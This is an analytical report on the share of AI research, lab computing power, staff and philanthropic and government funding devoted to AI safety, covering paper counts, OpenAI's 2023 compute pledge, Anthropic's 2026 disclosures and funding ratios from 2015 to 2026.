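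The conferences still publish very little on the most extreme risks. The three-conference count includes 101 papers on biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, deception by models, and control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do), and *Whose Safety?* counts 28. In both cases, that is less than 0.2% of all accepted papers. Researchers publish much of their work on these subjects in preprints, company reports and blog posts, which neither count includes.

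## Safety's share of work inside the leading AI companies

About 15% of the generative AI papers that five leading companies published between 2020 and early 2025 were on safety and reliability. Safety's share of the companies' resources seems to be lower. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power during one week in July 2026. OpenAI's best-known safety team reportedly received 1 to 2% of the company's computing power before OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

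The leading AI companies need separate figures because they build the most capable AI systems and keep much of their research private. Field-wide counts of papers or people reveal little about how these companies divide their effort, and their published spending totals usually cover the whole business.

### Published papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It draws on 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

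The study defines safety and reliability research broadly, as technical and policy work that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or that makes models safer or more reliable, before or after release. A keyword search for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" kept about half of the papers. An OpenAI model then checked the remaining papers against the definition and rejected around two thirds, leaving 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

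Safety papers make up 15% of generative AI papers from companies (383 of 2,540) and 12% of those from universities (795 of 6,899). The table that summarises the data has a row for "all" generative AI papers, which lists 2,157 from companies and 6,104 from universities and would make the shares 18% and 13%. That row must leave out the safety papers, because its two counts and the two safety counts add up to 9,439, the size of the whole dataset.

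In those figures, a paper counts in full for an institution even if most of its authors work elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues also calculated fractional authorship, which credits each institution according to its share of the authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper. With this adjustment, safety's share is 16.7% for companies and 12.2% for universities, little different from the full-count figures.

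The company figure mostly reflects Google DeepMind, which produced 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after the adjustment. OpenAI produced 64 and Anthropic 62. For these two companies, Strauss and colleagues added papers and research posts from the companies' websites and papers from an earlier dataset that contained only safety research. These additions may have raised safety's share at both.

The companies concentrate their safety work on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities now produce most of the research on ethics and bias. A company could therefore devote a high share of its work to safety under this broad definition and still neglect some of the problems it covers.

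### Trends at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Strauss and colleagues don't report safety's share for each year, but *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates a trend for three companies. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model used only the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study counts an item as safety if its safety probability rounds to one, then fits a separate trend line for each company.

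Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The author called the fall at Anthropic the biggest surprise in the data. People in the AI safety community generally believe Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than the other two do. One explanation in the post is that safety research held steady while the teams working on products such as Claude Code began to publish more.

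These trends are weak evidence about how the companies divide their work:

- *The samples are small.* OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.
- *Titles can hide a paper's purpose.* A title about how a model represents numbers could belong to a safety project or to an attempt to improve its arithmetic.
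- *The items differ.* A paper in Google DeepMind's index may be routine, while a post on a company's front page is partly publicity. The author thinks the index is a better guide to how researchers spend their time, and that OpenAI sets a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does.

A falling safety share at Anthropic doesn't mean that the company does less safety research than its rivals. Arb Research's review of technical safety work in 2025 listed 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. The review listed only a selection of each company's work, so these counts don't establish which company does the most.

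An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), counted safety papers at the same three companies but had no total paper count from which to calculate safety's share. It found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on technical ways to make advanced AI unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. That is about 31 a year, compared with about 73 a year in the data from Strauss and colleagues, who included two more companies and used a much broader definition of safety research.

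Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback and 19 were about the inner workings of models (mechanistic interpretability). None were about controlling a model that might be misaligned. The count was probably too low. Arthur Conmy wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability.

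### How publication choices distort the share

A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capabilities research secret will appear to do more safety work than it does. Suppose it publishes a fraction *p* of its safety research and a fraction *q* of everything else. Then:

published safety ÷ other published work = (*p* ÷ *q*) × (all safety research ÷ all other research)

If *p* and *q* are equal, the published share is accurate. The table shows the formula's results for the 383 safety papers and 2,157 other papers from the five companies.

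| How readily companies publish safety research, compared with other research | Safety's actual share of research |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | 26% |
| Equally | 15% |
| Twice as readily | 8% |
| Three times as readily | 6% |
| Five times as readily | 3% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is right. Competition gives the companies a strong reason to hide methods that make models more capable. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They also cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

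Companies hold back safety research too. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing the details of a safeguard can help people defeat it, and that some safety methods also make a model more useful, which gives companies a reason to hide them from competitors. Researchers may also not want to write a paper. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cites safety researchers at Google DeepMind, known to its author, who report difficulty getting permission to publish. Still, the commercial reasons for secrecy apply to most capabilities research and only some safety research, so safety's true share is more likely to be below 15% than above it.

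Growing secrecy can also make safety's share of research appear to rise. If the companies published half as much of their non-safety research and changed nothing else, safety's published share would rise from 15% to 26%. This could explain some of OpenAI's apparent increase but not Anthropic's decrease, because greater secrecy about capabilities would have raised Anthropic's published share.

A second bias works in the other direction, because companies do a lot of safety work that never becomes a separate research project. Engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests while preparing it for release, and build filters to detect misuse. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, so a company could reasonably classify work like training with human feedback as either.

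Safety monitoring can use a lot of computing even if it produces no papers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI gave that figure for new monitoring it announced in August 2026. If the figure means 20 extra units of computing for every 100 that the monitored work already used, monitoring takes up a sixth of the new total. This computing goes to running AI systems safely, so it should not count towards a share of research.

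The first bias probably makes the published share an overestimate of safety's share of research. Because of the second, even an accurate research share would understate how much a company does to make its products safe.

### Safety staff

Counting staff would avoid the problem of unpublished papers, but most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. McAleese puts Google DeepMind's safety staff at 30, while his reader puts it at more than 40. Using the higher figure would raise any estimate of safety's share of the company's staff by at least a third.

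Teams this small can also change quickly, since ten departures would remove a third of a 30-person team. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was working out how to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who had left by that August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

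Reorganisations make safety staffing harder to track. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving its Superalignment team and folding it into wider research when Sutskever and Leike left. Counting staff by team name would show a fall to zero, even if some members continued the same work elsewhere in the company, while counting by job description might show no change. Measuring the trend reliably would require a company to report how much time its researchers spend on safety, whichever team they belong to.

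### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling far more capable AI. This is the best-known numerical commitment an AI company has made to safety research.

OpenAI never kept its promise to the Superalignment team, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's total computing budget never came close to the promised 20%. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that percentage refers to the number of chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips are slower.

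OpenAI described the commitment differently in a 2024 letter, as a pledge to AI safety in general. On that reading, work by other teams would count towards the 20%, and the team's small budget would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The accounts of the team's rejected requests would still show that the researchers working most directly on the problem lacked computing power.

The schedule was also unclear. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz quotes, said OpenAI never settled whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years.

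Both readings also refer to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which soon became a small part of its total. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. The table shows what would happen to each version of the pledge if a company started with 100 units of computing power a year and its supply tripled annually.

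| Year | Total units | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A company that promised safety a share of the computing power it had on a given date could keep that promise in full and still end up giving safety less than 1% of its computing power, if its total grew enough. To maintain safety's share, a pledge has to refer to the computing power available in each period.

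### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, and that research and development led by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

One week is a short period for such an estimate. If a training run that used half of Anthropic's research computing had ended just before that week, and nothing had replaced it, safety's share would have doubled to 12% with no increase in safety work. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow AI development. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor measures like this one.

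Safety's share of computing power is also a poor guide to its share of staff. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less computing than training the most advanced models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Safety could therefore make up well over 6% of the company's research staff.

Safety's share of a company's work depends on what it is measured against, as it does for the whole field. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use all their computing power. Their invented example is a company that uses 64% for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for filters that detect misuse, while the rest serves customers or sits idle.

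If all the other research is on safety, safety research takes 4% of this company's total computing power but 6% of its research computing. Counting the misuse filters as safety work raises safety's share of the total to 8%. A company could accurately report any of these figures, so comparisons between companies need a common rule for what counts as safety work and which total to measure it against.

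Measuring safety's share also requires a rule for work that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count any project that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule would stop companies from relabelling capabilities work as safety, but it would lower the measured safety share of companies whose safety methods also improve their products. Under their proposal, companies would describe a random sample of the projects they had classified as non-capabilities research, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure.

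Financial filings could also show how much a company spends on safety. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to prepare to sell shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, but that duty does not set a safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the document played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His ten main findings cover the company's cash, profits and computing commitments but include no figure for safety spending.

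The filing allows a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spends on computing for safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. If the July week was typical and all of that money had gone to research, safety's 6% share would be about $540 million. The real amount must be lower, since much of the computing served customers. This estimate excludes safety researchers' salaries.

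Even a large safety budget can shrink as a share of spending that grows this quickly. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Safety's computing budget would have had to grow about 90-fold in roughly three years to keep the same share.

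## Safety funding compared with AI investment, 2015 to 2025

Charitable funders committed roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025, or about 0.15% of that year's private AI investment. In 2015, known grants and donations totaled $1 million to $11 million, less than 0.1% of investment. Safety funding therefore seems to have grown faster than investment over the decade, though probably not in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, doubled its commitments that year, but private AI investment slightly more than doubled.

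These figures leave out the safety budgets of AI companies and all government programmes, which need a separate comparison.

### From lists of grants to a yearly ratio

To calculate a yearly ratio, an analyst has to choose the funders, collect their grants for each year, remove double-counted money, separate commitments from payments, and divide the total by AI investment in the same year.

Most lists of AI safety funders include five organizations. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has distributed money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which announced its closure in August 2026, made small grants, often to individuals. The other two are the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and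 Wendy Schmidt. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds newer funders, including the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

A count of safety funding should include only the AI part of each funder's giving. SFF recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, and about 86% of that, or $29 million, was for AI.

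Published totals for the same funder and year can differ severalfold. For Coefficient Giving in 2024, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which compiles events and grants from the field's history, gives about $28 million for technical safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $63.6 million for AI safety, based on grant data. Coefficient's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which means training people and supporting new organisations. The totals differ partly because they cover different categories and partly because the public grants database omits many grants.

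Missing grants can reverse a trend. In *Historical EA Funding Data*, Jacco (2025) first concluded that grantmaking in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible, had declined steadily since 2022. Readers then supplied more totals, and one warned that Coefficient's database might be missing half of the organization's 2025 grants on catastrophic risks. Jacco added the new data and withdrew the conclusion.

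Double counting, by contrast, inflates totals. LTFF received $3.1 million from Coefficient in 2023, so adding both funders' grants counts some dollars twice. Adding recipients' totals to funders' totals has the same effect. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI won commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and Georgetown's CSET, among others. Coefficient also funds CSET, so some of that money could be counted three times. Analysts can avoid this by counting each dollar only when it leaves the original donor.

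Commitments also differ from payments. In 2019, Coefficient committed $55 million over five years to found CSET. Recording the whole grant in 2019 would make funding appear to surge that year, but spreading it evenly adds only $11 million a year. Pledges are even less reliable. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million in 2022, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before FTX collapsed that November. The pledge probably covered other causes too, so safety did not lose the whole difference.

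A donation to a funder doesn't support safety work until the funder grants it. FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, about eight times what Coefficient granted for AI safety that year. Counting the gift as safety funding for 2021 would create a large spike without a matching increase in the money safety researchers received.

The table uses the year each funder reported a grant, because payment dates are rarely public. Safety funding is in millions of dollars, and private investment, from Stanford HAI, is in billions. A dash means there is no comparable figure, not that the funder gave nothing.

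| Year | Coefficient | SFF | LTFF | Other funding | Private AI investment ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | not yet founded | not yet founded | Elon Musk's donation to FLI: 10 | – |
| 2016 | 6.6 | not yet founded | not yet founded | – | – |
| 2017 | 43.2 | not yet founded | – | – | 25.7 |
| 2018 | – | not yet founded | – | – | 43.1 |
| 2019 | – | – | – | whole field: about 40 | 58.2 |
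| 2020 | – | – | – | whole field: 10 to 50 | 73.8 |
| 2021 | 81.7 | – | – | two donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: 19.6 | 145.4 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | FTX Future Fund: 18.7 | 113.0 |
| 2023 | 46 | 30 | 4.3 | – | 104.3 |
| 2024 | 63.6 (own total: 168) | 13.2 | 4 | FLI: 5; others: 15.4 | 151.5 |
| 2025 | 324 (own total: 351) | 29 | 1.2 | Longview: 60; Macroscopic: 30; AISTOF: 15; Schmidt Sciences: 10; Manifund: 6 | 344.7 |

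Coefficient's figures cover only technical safety up to 2021 but include other AI work after that. SFF's figures are also uncertain, because its website lists $41 million for all causes in 2024, about twice the $19.9 million on which the table's $13.2 million is based.

Grants also vary too much from year to year for a simple trend to predict them well. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's earlier AI grants and projected $105 million for 2025. The line explained only 40% of the variation, and the actual 2025 total was more than three times the projection.

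### The ratio in 2015, 2020, 2023 and 2025

For 2015, the low estimate of safety funding includes only Coefficient's grants, and the high estimate adds all of Musk's donation to FLI. Private AI investment that year has to be estimated. If it made up the same 48% of corporate AI investment as in 2017, it was about $12 billion.

The 2020 range is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of spending on reducing AI risk. The 2023 figure is the sum of grants by Coefficient, SFF and LTFF. Removing Coefficient's support for LTFF would lower that sum by only $2 million or $3 million.

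The 2025 figure of $502 million adds Coefficient's own total to those of the seven other funders in the table. These totals overlap slightly because AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund. Longview may also have directed some of the same money as Coefficient. If all of Longview's money overlapped with Coefficient's, the total would be about $440 million.

| Year | Safety grants | Private AI investment | Ratio | Investment per dollar of safety grants |
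|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2–11.2 million | about $12 billion | 0.01–0.09% | $1,100–10,000 |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | $73.8 billion | 0.01–0.07% | $1,500–7,400 |
| 2023 | about $80 million | $104.3 billion | 0.08% | $1,300 |
| 2025 | about $500 million | $344.7 billion | 0.15% | $690 |

The ratio's apparent doubling between 2023 and 2025 may come entirely from better records. In 2024, Coefficient's own total was 2.6 times the figure from its grant data. If the same was true in 2023, safety grants that year came to about $155 million, and the ratio was already 0.15%.

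The long-run trend also depends on the starting year. Coefficient's recorded AI grants grew 7.5-fold between 2017 and 2025, while private AI investment grew 13-fold, so the ratio of grants to investment fell by almost half. But the 2017 grants included $30 million in general support for OpenAI, then a small non-profit research group, and it is debatable whether this counts as safety funding. Without that grant, Coefficient's AI grants grew 25-fold and the ratio rose by about 80%.

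Cumulative totals provide a rough check on the yearly ratios. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database covering $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders. Private AI investment from 2017 to 2025 totals $1.06 trillion, so the ratio is 0.26%. This should be higher than the yearly ratios because the database includes some government money and grants from 2026. The ratio is also approximate because Manifund (2026) used AI to assign most of the cause labels and guessed the totals of funders that do not report their giving.

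### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

Private AI investment fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023. Coefficient's recorded AI safety grants fell more steeply over the same period, by 44%, from $81.7 million to $46 million.

The fall in grants may be partly due to timing, because the 2021 total includes multi-year awards, such as $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Coefficient was not cutting back overall. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that its giving to all causes stayed at about $650 million a year from 2022 until 2025, when it rose to about $1 billion.

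The FTX Future Fund had given somewhere between $19 million and $32 million to AI safety in about six months, a large sum for the field at the time, so its disappearance was a real loss. But FTX was a cryptocurrency business, and its failure had nothing to do with investors' enthusiasm for AI. Safety grants and AI investment both declined in this period, but there is little sign that one caused the other.

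Both then recovered at similar rates. In 2024, private investment rose by 45% and Coefficient's recorded AI grants by 38%.

### The surge of 2025

In 2025, private AI investment rose by 128%. Coefficient Giving increased its safety commitments by 109%, from $168 million to $351 million, by far its highest annual total. Its commitments therefore fell from 0.111% of private AI investment to 0.102%, a decline of 8%.

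OpenAI's $40 billion funding round accounts for this decline. Without it, private investment would have doubled and Coefficient's ratio would have risen by 4%, so it is safer to say that Coefficient kept pace with investment than that it fell behind.

SFF fell behind private investment, as its giving to all causes dropped from $41 million to $35 million, according to Manifund. Combined giving by Coefficient and SFF grew by 85%, but private investment grew faster, so the ratio of giving to investment fell by about a fifth. Longview more than doubled the money it directed, which made up part of the difference.

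Coefficient Giving's growth came partly from new donors and partly from a change in priorities. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, which is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. That was over twice as much as the year before. AI safety also rose from about a quarter of its total giving to about a third.

### Government money

Public programmes need their own comparison, because governments also pay for a great deal of general AI research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists the main safety programmes, mostly since 2023:

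| Programme | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it | 159 |
| Safeguarded AI, from the UK research agency ARIA | 74 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 36.5 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) | 20 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 19.7 |
| US centre for AI standards at NIST, the national standards agency | 10 |
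| GARD, a robustness programme from the US defence research agency DARPA | 10 |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 |

These add up to $339 million, but most are announced budgets and some include private money. The British total includes the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million with backers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient supplied $5 million of the NSF programme's $20 million.

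*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is plausible for 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce and the three funders with figures for that year gave about $80 million. It was no longer true over 2024 and 2025, when Coefficient alone committed $519 million, more than all the programmes in the table combined.

The United States has the best data for calculating safety's share of public AI spending. Stanford HAI counts about $5.9 billion in federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements in 2024, up from about $0.12 billion in 2015. The NSF programme and the centre at NIST each accounted for about $10 million in 2024, for a combined 0.34% of federal AI spending. The NSF programme alone was about 0.5% of the NSF's AI grants.

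These shares understate total public support for safety because many academics work on it with ordinary research grants that no one labels as safety funding.

Britain probably devotes a larger share of its public AI money to safety, but the share can't be calculated properly from the available figures. Stanford HAI counts $454 million in British public AI contracts for 2024 but leaves out grants, which excludes much of the country's research funding. The share also depends on what counts as safety. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils, announced £117 million in 2022 for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priorities. Counting all of it would raise the British safety total by almost two thirds, though most of the students will probably work on subjects other than safety.

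Public and private money also depend on each other. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the American, British and European testing bodies as small teams that need outside help to carry out their basic mandates. Founders Pledge gave $700,000 to two non-profits that test AI models' ability to manipulate people, partly so that the EU AI Office could enforce its rules.

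### What investment buys and grants do not

Private investment and safety grants pay for different things. Investors fund data centres, sales teams and customer support as well as research, and they expect a return. A company that earns one can raise more money or pay for growth from its revenue, while a safety group usually has to ask its donors again.

Venture capital also funds some safety work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $268.5 million of it in five companies that sell AI security or interpretability products, including $108.5 million for Protect AI. This money counts as private AI investment, and none of it is in the grant totals.

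The biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. As a rough upper limit, calculated earlier, Anthropic could have spent $540 million on computing for this research in six months of 2026, more than all safety grants in 2025. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing growth rates but doesn't measure safety's share of AI money.

Comparing safety grants with research spending alone would be fairer, but no worldwide total for AI research spending exists. The closest figure is the $143.2 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, models, research and governance in 2025. The table below divides safety grants by that amount, by half of it, and by a fifth of it. The half and the fifth are guesses at how much of it pays for research. The last row instead uses American public grants for AI, which mostly pay for research.

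| Compared with | Amount | Safety grants as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All private AI investment, 2025 | $344.7 billion | 0.15% |
| Infrastructure, models, research and governance, 2025 | $143.2 billion | 0.35% |
| Half of that category | $71.6 billion | 0.7% |
| One fifth of that category | $28.6 billion | 1.7% |
| US public AI grants, 2024 | $5.05 billion | 2–4% |

The last row uses charitable safety grants from 2024. These totaled about $100 million using the $63.6 million figure for Coefficient, or about $205 million using Coefficient's own total.

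Using a low guess at AI research spending instead of all AI investment raises the 2025 ratio of safety money to AI money twelvefold. That is more than the ratio appears to have changed since 2020, at least if spending in 2020 was near the top of Ord's range. Readers can't interpret such a ratio, including the 10,000 to 1 sometimes heard in public debate, unless they know which kind of AI spending it uses.

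The research-only ratio could still have changed differently from the main ratio. If companies now spend a larger share of their investment on data centres than in 2015, research spending has grown more slowly than investment, and safety grants have grown more relative to research spending than the main ratio indicates.

### Commitments for 2026

Funders expect to give far more in 2026 than in 2025. In September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety during the year, including $352 million in August alone. Manifund's 2026 estimates for 13 funders total about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025 in the same table.

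Several large grants make up part of Coefficient's total:

- *Resolution*, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.
- *Redwood Research* is to receive more than $70 million over two years.
- *Epoch AI* is to receive $68 million over three years.
- *A new institute* that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, received an initial $10 million.

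These are commitments, and some of the money will be paid out in later years. The Redwood and Epoch grants come to about $58 million a year if spread evenly, or $138 million if counted entirely in 2026.

The $1.85 billion also includes a less certain $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand risks from AI, but it had not published a list of them by November 1. Some money may be counted twice, because Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round.

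The AI Index does not yet cover investment in 2026. The ratio of safety funding to private AI investment would fall that year only if investment exceeded about $1.1 trillion, if Manifund's totals are right, or about $980 billion, if Coefficient's growth is typical. Both amounts are around three times the 2025 record.

### Is the field short of money or people?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that the field "remains underfunded relative to the scale of the risks". Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to address climate change in 2023, which Coefficient estimated was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

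That multiple implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with other totals. Even the low end is more than twice the total of about $205 million, which already includes Coefficient's own figure. Coefficient may know of many unpublished grants or count much more security work. If its estimate is right, AI safety funding was 0.3% to 0.5% of private AI investment in 2024. If the lower total is right, climate change received more than 40 times as much as AI safety.

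Comparing AI safety funding with climate funding doesn't establish how much AI safety needs. Climate change could be overfunded, or its solutions could cost more. Coefficient Giving's stronger argument, which also appears in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, is that companies have weak commercial incentives to pay for safety. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't the company's customers, so the market would underfund safety work however large the AI industry became.

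Coefficient Giving also argued that the field needs more donors as well as more money. For example, a group that advises conservative politicians gains credibility from conservative funders. Many groups also don't want to get most of their money from one source. For reasons like these, Coefficient estimated that outside donors could find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' least valuable AI safety grants. Coefficient was appealing for donors at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

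The contrary view is that the field lacks people who can use the money well. Coefficient Giving has moved towards this view, saying in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them and that staff time was the main limit on its own impact. Figures from Manifund may explain why. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on the team responsible for an expected $250 million.

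Experienced researchers may be the field's scarcest resource. In summer 2023, the training programme MATS received 460 applications and accepted about 60 people, at a cost of less than $1 million. Applicants were plentiful and the cost was low by the standards of large funders, so a more likely limit was the number of researchers able to supervise newcomers. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

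More funding can ease a shortage of people, but it takes time. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to double its research team from 15 to more than 30 within a year and train at least 20 fellows annually. Coefficient argues that a dollar now is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years because they need time to hire and plan. It also encourages groups to offer higher salaries, which could attract people from AI companies, and to buy more computing power so the same researchers can run larger experiments.

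Recent growth rates suggest that AI safety is now limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of money. McAleese's count of safety staff grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, while Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026. Unless hiring has sped up as much, far more money is available per experienced researcher than two years ago. Individual groups can still be short of funds, especially if their work needs a lot of computing power or they can't accept money from the largest donors.

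## Testing whether jumps after milestones exceeded AI's own growth

Safety research grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but so did AI research as a whole. Safety grew faster at the leading machine learning conferences, where its share of accepted papers more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. Much of that rise came with the field's turn to language models, although the number of safety papers also grew faster than the number of language-model papers in 2024. The evidence for jumps after earlier milestones is weak or missing.

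### Calculating the excess

The test measures safety's excess growth across a milestone, which is its log growth minus the denominator's. Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose 3.7-fold, from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, a log growth of 1.30. All accepted papers rose 1.35-fold, a log growth of 0.30. The difference of 1.00 is excess growth, equivalent to a 2.7-fold rise in safety's share of accepted papers, and makes up about 77% of the log growth in safety papers. Across the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*, excess growth was also 77% of the total.

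From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the total number of accepted papers grew 4.4-fold, so the field's expansion accounts for about a third of the growth in safety papers on a log scale. The true fraction is probably a little higher, because the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025, and safety's share there matches its share at the other two conferences, the fraction will be 37%.

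For a milestone to coincide with a jump, safety's share must not only have risen but have risen faster than it was already rising.

Chance matters too when the counts are small. If the number of safety papers varies randomly from year to year, the excess growth has a 95% margin of error of roughly

± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the numbers of safety papers in the two years. For 2023 and 2024 the margin is 0.22, so the share rose between 2.2-fold and 3.4-fold. For 2020 and 2021, with 26 and 31 safety papers, the margin is 0.52, and nothing short of a 70% rise in the share would stand out from chance. The formula ignores classification errors, so the real uncertainty is larger.

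### Submission delays

Conference papers lag behind events. Researchers need time to do the work, and conferences stop taking submissions months before they meet. ICLR's deadline is usually in September or early October for a conference the following spring, ICML's is around the end of January for the summer, and NeurIPS's is in May or early June for December. Researchers often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, which adds months.

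The ICLR 2023 submission deadline was about two months before ChatGPT's release. ICML's was eight weeks after the release, and NeurIPS's was two months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The ICLR papers, which made up 24% of the three conferences' papers that year, therefore could not have been a response to ChatGPT. All three deadlines fell after GPT-4's release for the first time in 2024.

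Comparing 2022 with 2023 would therefore miss most of any reaction to ChatGPT. Similarly, OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper about a week before the 2020 NeurIPS deadline, so 2020 belongs with the years before GPT-3.

Preprints would date a jump more precisely than formal publications because they often appear months earlier, as Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of language models. A monthly count of safety preprints, using the same definition of safety research throughout, could show whether the rise began before or after a particular release.

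### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The yearly data on safety research before 2019 are too sparse to test whether a jump followed.

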